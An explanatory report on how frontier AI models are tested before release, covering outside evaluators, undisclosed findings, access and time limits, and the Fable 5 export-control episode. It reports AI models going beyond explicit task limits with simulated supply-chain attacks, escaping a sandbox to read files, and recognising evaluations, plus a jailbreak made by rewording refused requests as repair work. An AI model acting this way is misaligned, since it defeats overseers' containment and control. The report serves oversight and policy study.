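# Anonymous and unpublished safety findings in decisions to release frontier AI models

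## Who tests a frontier AI model, and who decides whether it is released?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models. For each model, someone must decide whether to launch it, delay it or restrict it to certain users, and, after launch, whether to withdraw it. These release decisions rest largely on test findings about what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. Outsiders can check some of these findings, but others come from unnamed testers, unpublished reports or employees who cannot speak openly.

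Such tests are called evaluations, and an evaluator is a person or organisation that tests a model, or a developer's safety practices, and reports the findings. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluators typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure ability, for instance at hacking or biology, while others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for.

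A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and also build protections around the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added a system that sent certain risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model that lacked the reasoning ability to answer them, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

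A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful tasks without a redesign for each, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than a narrow one that works on only a few. OpenAI accepts in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of the current type, and it aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources.

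Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail, to find weaknesses. People may write the attacks by hand, or other AI models may generate them in bulk. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes both methods and mixtures of them, used by staff and by outsiders. Developers write up the results in a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards. They usually publish the card at release and can revise it later. OpenAI amended the Astra card several times in September 2026, once to correct scores from a misconfigured test.

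### One model from first tests to launch

OpenAI followed a common two-stage process before releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In this process, the developer's own staff first assess whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold of ability. If it has, they add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This process is typical of leading developers, according to the technical report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies.

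The most important threshold for Astra concerned hacking. OpenAI sets its thresholds in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

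The early evidence came from ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because Astra might have seen these flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled another and used that instead. Staff therefore built a second test from more recent flaws, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and an operating system, supervising it without helping. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but that build turned out to lack some of the usual defences, and Astra needed 12 more hours to attack the official version. It produced a working attack on the operating system in less than 12 hours.

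That evidence led to the Critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. OpenAI's red-teamers had an advantage over ordinary users because they could read the model's internal reasoning and the safeguards' rules. They found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added mitigations.

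Outside organisations also tested Astra. Irregular, a security company, ran its own hacking tests. On the largest set, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and its predecessor solved 34. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, tested versions with and without safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, examined abilities that might let the model evade monitoring. It ran short of time for the tests on multi-step tasks and made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall. Four "private red-teaming organizations", which OpenAI does not name, looked for jailbreaks that got past the safeguards and left the model's abilities intact, but found none.

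Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Different targets or levels of effort may explain the difference (OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 helper agents). Readers cannot check this, because OpenAI withheld the product names and configurations to protect systems that might still be unpatched.

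OpenAI's staff gathered their evidence on the safeguards in an internal Safeguards Report. The report includes detail that could help attackers, and the public received only a summary. The company's Safety Advisory Group drew on the report to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for launch.

### How independent the testers are, and what they are for

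Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, sort evaluations by their distance from the developer. First-party evaluation is done in-house, second-party evaluation is done by outsiders under contract, and third-party evaluation is done by researchers who have no contract with the developer. Longpre and Appel see grey areas throughout, and real organisations can be hard to classify. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, takes no payment from AI companies for its work. But NPR reports that METR has disclosed an incentive to stay on cordial terms with these companies, because they give it free use of their products and access to unreleased models. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access to internal systems and staff, are even harder to classify.

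Companies and journalists mostly use "third-party evaluator" more loosely, to mean any evaluator outside the developer, paid or unpaid. Readers can infer little from the term, used this way, about an evaluator's independence, which depends on payment, contract and access.

Access also limits what a test can find. Testing a version without safeguards shows the model's raw ability, and testing one with safeguards shows whether they hold. Ahmad and colleagues point out that findings on an early version may be obsolete by launch, while tests of the finished product in public use come after people already have it. Short deadlines also limit testing. SecureBio agreed to five business days with Astra and reduced the scope of its assessment, but in the end received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business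 days or more. The AI Security Institute's 2024 *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* allows one to two weeks for a standard round of tests and several weeks for the most thorough.

As to purpose, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three jobs that outside tests can do:

- Confirmation is a check on the developer's own work. The assessor re-runs the developer's tests, reviews whether they measure what they should, or follows the reasoning from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe.
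- Robustness testing examines the same safety claims by other methods, which the assessor chooses. Red-teaming by outsiders belongs here.
- Supplementation adds expertise or capacity that the developer lacks, such as a biosecurity specialist's help in designing a test.

Most of the outside work on Astra was robustness testing. Supplementation is less visible in the card, but several of OpenAI's in-house biology tests used questions or unpublished data from outside laboratories. There was much less confirmation, and the closest to it was a set of virology questions from SecureBio that both organisations put to the model. Their results agree reasonably well. OpenAI reported 55.8%, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct, and SecureBio, which left out refused questions, reported 57.8%. OpenAI describes no comparable outside repeat of the expert-led hacking tests, on which the Critical rating was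 partly based.

Confirming a result is difficult because a faithful repeat may need a near-identical version of the model and detailed documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, and the developer may consider some of that too sensitive to share. None of the three jobs amounts to certification. The AI Security Institute considered the science not advanced enough for an outside test to give confident assurance that a system is safe, and evaluators who spoke to NPR in 2026 still doubted how far results apply outside the test setting.

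### Who makes the decision

The developer's leadership usually decides whether to release a model, under a safety policy the company wrote itself. Outside evaluators can advise or warn, but they cannot block a release. No law requires a developer to use one; the European Union's AI Act only recommends it, according to NPR.

Since 2026 the US government has sometimes had a say as well. Its main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By May 2026 five leading US developers had agreed to give CAISI access to models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In June President Trump ordered officials to design a further voluntary scheme. It would let developers give the government access to highly capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners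 receive them, under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. This part of the order cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory licence or preclearance, under a clause quoted in the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

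A government request can delay a release even when compliance is voluntary. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Reuters reported that only a small group of vetted partners would have the model at first. The request came from two White House offices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Earlier that month, the government had gone beyond requests and imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 after an unpublished report by another company's researchers. Global access returned about two weeks later, according to Bove (2026).

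### What is withheld, and from whom

Participants in this process may withhold the tester's identity, the evidence (results, transcripts, working attacks), the method, or the terms of engagement (the pay, time, access and publication rights the tester accepted). Whether they withhold it from the public, the developer or the decision-maker matters just as much. Even if the public never sees a finding, the developer may have received the evidence and tried to refute it. In such an adversarial challenge, someone with a reason to disagree can see the evidence, test it and reply, before the decision or soon after. If the evidence is hidden from the developer, the party with the strongest motive to find a mistake cannot check it.

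SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* is at the open end of the range, since SecureBio is named as the evaluator, summarised its findings in its own words and linked to its full assessment. Even a public report may have been redacted, meaning that material was removed before publication, usually at the developer's request. CAISI is also a named evaluator, but much of its work is not public. According to Tom's Hardware, it had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models.

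An unnamed tester can still produce a result that others can reproduce. OpenAI asks the four unnamed red-teaming organisations to submit a record of each attack so that its staff can repeat it. If the attack works again, the tester's name hardly matters to OpenAI. But these organisations reported no qualifying jailbreak, and nobody can check that result by repeating an attack. Its value depends on the skill and effort of testers whom the public cannot identify.

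The public has less information when an unnamed tester's finding appears only in the developer's summary. Anthropic reported that "a partner" in external testing saw Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, and its summary does not name the partner or give anyone else's severity rating.

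Testing methods can be secret even when the public knows who is testing and why. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The June order also provides for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities. Morrison Foerster notes that officials may share the resulting assessments with developers as appropriate, so a developer could learn that its model had crossed the government's threshold without learning how it was tested.

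Summaries of outside testing can easily leave out the terms the testers worked under. OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work on Astra gives the scores, while SecureBio itself disclosed the four-day limit.

An anonymous report can hide its author from the developer as well. Longpre and Appel want developers to build a channel through which researchers can report a flaw anonymously and still answer questions while the company reproduces and fixes it. The developer would then have the evidence without knowing who supplied it, and if the flaw was relevant to a launch, the executives deciding on the release would not know either. Anyone whose identity is hidden from the public, the developer or the decision-maker is an undisclosed source. Decision-makers can also lack evidence. For example, an official who has only a developer's public system card has not seen the internal report behind it.

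Developers can share safety findings with some outsiders without publishing them. For tests of biological risk, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes one level of detail for the public, another for trusted expert networks and a third that stays private. Similarly, OpenAI did not publish the bioweapon scenarios behind its safeguards for Astra but showed them to selected outsiders for feedback.

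Much of this secrecy has a sound reason. A working jailbreak is dangerous, and even a report that a certain misuse is possible may draw attention to it. Developers have trade secrets to protect, such as training data and model weights. Researchers outside the companies may fear legal action, since terms of service can prohibit "reverse engineering" or automated data collection. Internal reporters, meaning employees or contractors who raise safety concerns inside or outside the company, may fear losing their jobs. Governments have to consider national security, because a realistic test may draw on sensitive knowledge of who might attack and how. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that disclosing less reduces public trust and makes it harder for other researchers to repeat a study. Each reason also justifies withholding only some of the information. The danger of a method is a reason to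 keep the method private, but seldom a reason to withhold the tester's name or the number of days the testing took.

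## What do developers' published reports reveal about their outside testers?

The public usually learns about outside testing from system cards, and developers vary widely in what they include. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra names Irregular, SecureBio and the AI Security Institute, but not the four red-teaming organisations that searched for jailbreaks. It has separate sections for the institute's work on monitoring and its tests of alignment (roughly, whether the model does what people intend), and another for Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

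When a developer names a tester, readers can look for the tester's own account. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, explains that the company used three sets of hacking tests and built one of them, FrontierCyber, from real systems grouped by predicted difficulty. Such accounts are not wholly independent, because the developer normally reviews and approves them before publication, under contract terms excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Unwelcome results are still sometimes published. The AI Security Institute found that when the limits of its assigned task were explicit, Astra sometimes went beyond the task and even carried out simulated supply-chain attacks, according to a summary in Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

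Anthropic's latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, with stricter safeguards in Fable. The AI Security Institute, METR and a third organisation, Frontier Design, tested it before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also cited an unnamed security firm, which reported that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. This claim makes the product look good, but readers cannot ask an unnamed firm how it chose the code or the rival models.

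A report that names an outside tester still reveals little about the tester's finding if it reduces that finding to a phrase. In the summary of its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model well below its human engineers at automated AI research and added that METR's testing "was consistent with this conclusion". That could mean the testing strongly supported the conclusion or was too limited to contradict it.

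Google did not name the outside testers in its safety reporting on Gemini 3 in 2025. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that named testers could at least have confirmed Google's basic facts on launch day and said that nothing had horrified them, even if their full reports needed more time. That December, Google DeepMind (2025) listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who had tested its models, including Gemini 3. The list does not link any of the three to a finding.

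Google has since expanded its reporting. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on independent external testing and another within its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. xAI, which makes the Grok models, discloses the least about its outside testers of the four developers compared here. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) refers to them as "third-party evaluators" who received an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved before it was finished.

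| Model | How outside testers appear | Access and time made public |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | By name: AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio. Unnamed: four "private red-teaming organizations" | SecureBio had versions with and without safeguards, for four working days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, November 2026) | By name: AI Security Institute, Frontier Design, METR. Unnamed: a security firm | Testing of the underlying model before release |
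| Gemini 3 (Google, 2025) | Unnamed at launch; Google DeepMind named three testers later | Very little, in Mowshowitz's judgment |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI, April 2026) | "Third-party evaluators" | An early checkpoint |

### How fully developers describe the tests

A tester's name is of limited use if readers cannot tell how the test worked. Google's report on Gemini 4 runs to 217 pages, but Mowshowitz complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that it gives many scores with no way to tell what they mean.

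McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what developers should report, starting with benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. The group included staff of METR and SecureBio. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups:

- Threat relevance: which danger the test bears on, what result would establish or rule out a dangerous ability, and an example question with an answer.
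- Construction and grading: the number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how anyone checked the grading.
- Elicitation: the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the techniques the testers used to get the model's best performance.
- Performance: typical or maximum scores, the uncertainty around them, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
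- Baseline: how well human experts did on the same test, or why a human comparison was not feasible.
- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, what would have proved it wrong, predictions about the near future, how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment, and any notable disagreement about them.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports then public. Some criteria are alternatives (one set applies to human graders, another to automated ones), so the results cover 23 criteria. The researchers scored each criterion on the best example they could find in any of the three reports. Even on this generous measure, developers fully met eight criteria,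 partly met eight and did not meet the other seven.

Individual tests scored lower, because no developer followed all the good examples at once. The best-reported test in the o3 report, on laboratory protocols, at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and a test on long-form biological risk questions met 8 of 22. No test in the Opus 4 report met more than 11 of 23. The maximum for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 5 of 19.

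None of the reports included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what result would have overturned the developer's conclusion. The last omission matters most for release decisions, because without that statement outsiders have trouble judging whether the test could have affected the launch.

Smaller omissions can mislead too. On SecureBio's virology test, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1, which looks like no progress. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later ran the harder version that it recommends, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. OpenAI did disclose the format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, but a reader of the o3 report had no warning that the easier version might have reached its ceiling. With Gemini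 2.5 Pro, Google compared the scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. (The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favours the model.)

These scores warrant some caution. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that scoring involved judgment, though two of them scored most tests independently and the companies could object before the results were final. The three reports also predate the standard, and developers have published much longer reports since, so the 2025 scores may not hold for the cards of autumn 2026.

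STREAM's checklist also leaves out who ran the test, so a developer could score well without naming a single outside evaluator. Yet when a developer withheld a detail as sensitive, Reed and colleagues counted it as reported if a third party had attested to it. This is a reasonable way to handle dangerous material, but the attestation is of little use to readers who cannot find out who made it.

### Why limited access weakens a clean result

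*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluator's access into access to the model, information about it, and time. Access to the model can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. A black-box tester sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets testers examine all the internal computations and fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour.

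Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model that is significantly more capable than the last.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in ability or a case where the decision to deploy depends on the results.

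They believe the levels correspond to three standards in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means. Confusingly, the lowest level, AL1, matches what the Code calls "best practice", while AL2 matches "the state of the art" and AL3 matches "more innovative" processes.

By this classification, even fairly generous access is black-box if it leaves out the model's internals, as it did for GPT-5. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints and some of its own results. Testers working on hacking and biology had versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the chain of thought.

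Limited access makes it easier to miss a dangerous ability. From the outside, a model that refuses a task can look like one that cannot do it. Request limits may leave testers with too few runs for a statistically meaningful result. Red-teamers who can see a model's internal activity find weaknesses that prompts alone do not expose. A model may also hold back because it recognises a test, and testers may need to see its reasoning to notice. This last problem is growing. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, and that Anthropic accepts this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

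Poor access can also lead testers to overstate a danger, since they have less chance to repeat a surprising result. But others can repeat a reported attack, whereas the value of a clean result depends on how likely the test was to find an existing problem. If *p* is the probability, before testing, that the model has a dangerous ability, and *d* is the chance that the test would detect it, then the probability after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*), assuming no false alarms. In a hypothetical case where *p* is 20%, a clean result lowers the probability to about 2% if *d* is 90%, but only to about 15% if *d* is 30%. If a developer publishes a clean result without describing the testers' access, readers have to guess *d*.

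Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. A tester who can fine-tune the model and study its safety filters learns how to get round them, and that knowledge could leak. Outsiders can use next-word probabilities to work out details of the model's size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another, and supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, an interface that lets testers use the model without receiving a copy, and a dedicated liaison. They concede that some of the more ambitious privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome for large-scale use. These concerns are therefore strongest as reasons to withhold AL3 access, and much weaker as reasons to deny testers background information or another week of testing.

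### How long outside testers get

Testing time is the easiest part of outside testers' access to compare. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 to gather the testing periods that developers and evaluators had disclosed, then spot-checked the results. The list quotes system cards and testers' reports. The table shows a selection from it, plus SecureBio's own figure for GPT-6 Astra.

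| Model and release | Tester | Disclosed period |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AI Security Institute | Access from 7 days before launch |
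| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 working days |

The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI counted working days. For Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues likewise say that the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week. Anthropic acknowledged "fairly short notice" in that case.

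Under the European Union's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. No entry in the table reaches that. METR came closest with GPT-5. It received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and the model was released on 7 August. The sample excludes models whose testers' time is undisclosed, so it cannot establish what is normal in the industry. It may also overstate the time available, because a tester who receives access a week before launch does not necessarily complete a week's work.

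CAISI's testing is another example of the difference between how long a tester has access to a model and how long it spends testing. CAISI had access to Claude Opus 4.5 for one week, and the system card specifies only that this included at least two to three days of red-teaming.

### Following a finding to a decision

Readers of a system card may learn who tested a model, for how long and with what result, but not whether the developer acted on the findings. OpenAI's account of gpt-oss is unusually clear on this point. The gpt-oss models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them. Before release, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could fine-tune them to the "High" level of ability in biology or hacking, one step below "Critical" in its Preparedness Framework.

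OpenAI's staff deliberately fine-tuned the model for harmful tasks to estimate the worst case. Few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead. Over several weeks, it shared records of the test runs and details of the fine-tuning, and the assessors submitted structured recommendations. OpenAI changed its final fine-tuning process in response to some of their feedback. In the system card and an accompanying paper, it recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the others.

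A reader can therefore trace an outside criticism to OpenAI's response. The declined recommendations are especially useful because other experts can examine and dispute OpenAI's reasons. The review was still narrower than an independent test. The assessors worked from experiments that OpenAI had designed and run, so they could have missed a flaw that didn't show up in the material they were given. Their recommendations improved the estimate of risk, but OpenAI decided how much risk was acceptable.

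In the 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which is separate from the long safety report, Google states that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", as Mowshowitz quotes it. Readers cannot tell from this sentence what the red-teamers found, where the thresholds lay, or whether Google had to fix anything to meet them. Google discloses more in the safety report, where it acknowledges that it could not rule out the unprotected model approaching important thresholds for hacking and biological risk, and states that it added mitigations in response. But it describes its safeguards vaguely, which Mowshowitz interprets as protecting trade secrets, so outsiders cannot match a particular weakness to a particular repair.

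OpenAI's later reporting is also harder to trace. According to Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI disclosed in the overview of its November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 that it had adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. The overview describes both a problem and a remedy, which is more than many cards offer, but it does not credit anyone outside the company with the discovery or include an outside tester's assessment of the remedy.

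Sometimes a developer's report names an outside tester but contains no finding from it. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment at that stage. Anthropic reported this in the system card, as miclchen records, and launched the model on 5 February.

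## How did an unpublished report take Claude Fable 5 offline?

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and took it offline on the evening of Friday 12 June. In those three days, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of the model's safeguards and described it in an unpublished report. Amazon told senior US officials about it, and the Commerce Department then restricted Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, under export-control law. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

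Reporters obtained the Commerce Department's letters, and Anthropic published two accounts, but most other details come from officials and company insiders who spoke to reporters anonymously. These sources disagree about what Amazon's researchers achieved and whether Anthropic refused to act on it.

### The launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5, which had stricter safeguards, to the general public and gave Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use the model to find and repair software flaws. Anthropic had limited an earlier Mythos model to selected organisations since April because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for the public. The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended on its safeguards.

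Anthropic says that the US government, the AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company also says it warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were possible.

The two sides describe the government's attitude to the launch differently. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government the launch date several times and met no objection. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic goes further and claims it had explicit approval. But unnamed sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* say officials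 had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of President Trump's new executive order on AI. These accounts could all be true, since officials may have let the launch go ahead while expecting Anthropic to move fast if the safeguards failed.

### What Amazon found and whom it told

Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper and outlined its tests in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model (from Anthropic's older, less capable line) to look for security problems in open-source code with known flaws and in new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused, but it helped when the researchers reworded the request as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether a repair works. Moussouris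 does not count this as a bypass, because defenders need a model to do this kind of work.

Anthropic later disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Its 12 June statement had mentioned only that the model found a few minor, already known flaws. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns said that they centred on such "proofs of concept". Security teams write these to understand a flaw, but attackers can build on them too. Kahn (2026) argues in *'Fix this code'* that attackers could also use the technique itself to look for weaknesses, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it.

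*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned it on a call scheduled about something else, and that officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all developers' frontier models.

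In *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions gives a different version, saying that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. The two versions are consistent if the "request" was the suggestion that Jassy call Bessent. But if officials had asked Amazon to test Fable 5, the finding was closer to a commissioned evaluation than to a tip, and the government had more reason to explain how the testing came about.

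At least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. Officials told Fox Business that five other companies had themselves found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. That would be a much more serious finding, and five separate confirmations would be strong evidence. But the officials did not name the companies, and Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. Without names or reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the five companies tested Fable 5 independently, repeated Amazon's test or passed on a worry.

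### The demand and the order

Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials met on Friday morning to discuss the model, officials told Cai and Haslett. A White House official said the administration had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence, about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". It is unclear whether the agency repeated the attack or only read about it.

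An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. Officials describe a longer effort to persuade the company. One said they had talked to Anthropic for hours from early on Friday, which is hard to reconcile with a first call at 1 p.m. They also said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat. A company spokesperson called this "absolutely false", and a person close to Anthropic said Amodei was on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes of the first request.

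Amodei eventually took part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. He argued that the bypass was specific and posed less risk than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. Cairncross and Bessent were not persuaded.

Anthropic says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

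Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a single company that it now needs an export licence. The department does not normally publish such letters, so some of the secrecy was standard for this legal instrument. It has mostly used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). This order's scope was new. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, whereas the order covered foreign nationals everywhere. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

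Export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

### Who had seen the evidence

On Friday evening, an administration official described the source only as "another company", according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). On Saturday, David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had previously led the administration's AI policy, referred only to a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, in a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). Press reports identified the source as Amazon that same day. The Information first reported Jassy's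 calls, and the Wall Street Journal described the researchers' work, according to GeekWire. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

The press therefore identified the source within about a day, and Anthropic probably knew already, but the evidence stayed private for much longer. On Monday 15 June, security experts published an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter, and nearly 150 people had signed it by the next day. Three days later, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick a list of questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

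| Who | What they had seen | How this is known |
|---|---|---|
| Senior administration officials | Amazon's report, from 11 June | Unnamed sources |
| National Security Agency | Amazon's findings, by 12 June | An unnamed White House official |
| Anthropic | A demonstration and a report that it believed was the basis for the order; from the government, only verbal evidence by 12 June | Anthropic's statement |
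| Katie Moussouris | The paper, which Anthropic shared with her privately | Her own signed account |
| Other signers of the open letter | No copy of the paper when they signed | Moussouris's account |
| The four members of Congress | No technical evidence, judging by their requests of 18 June | Their letter |

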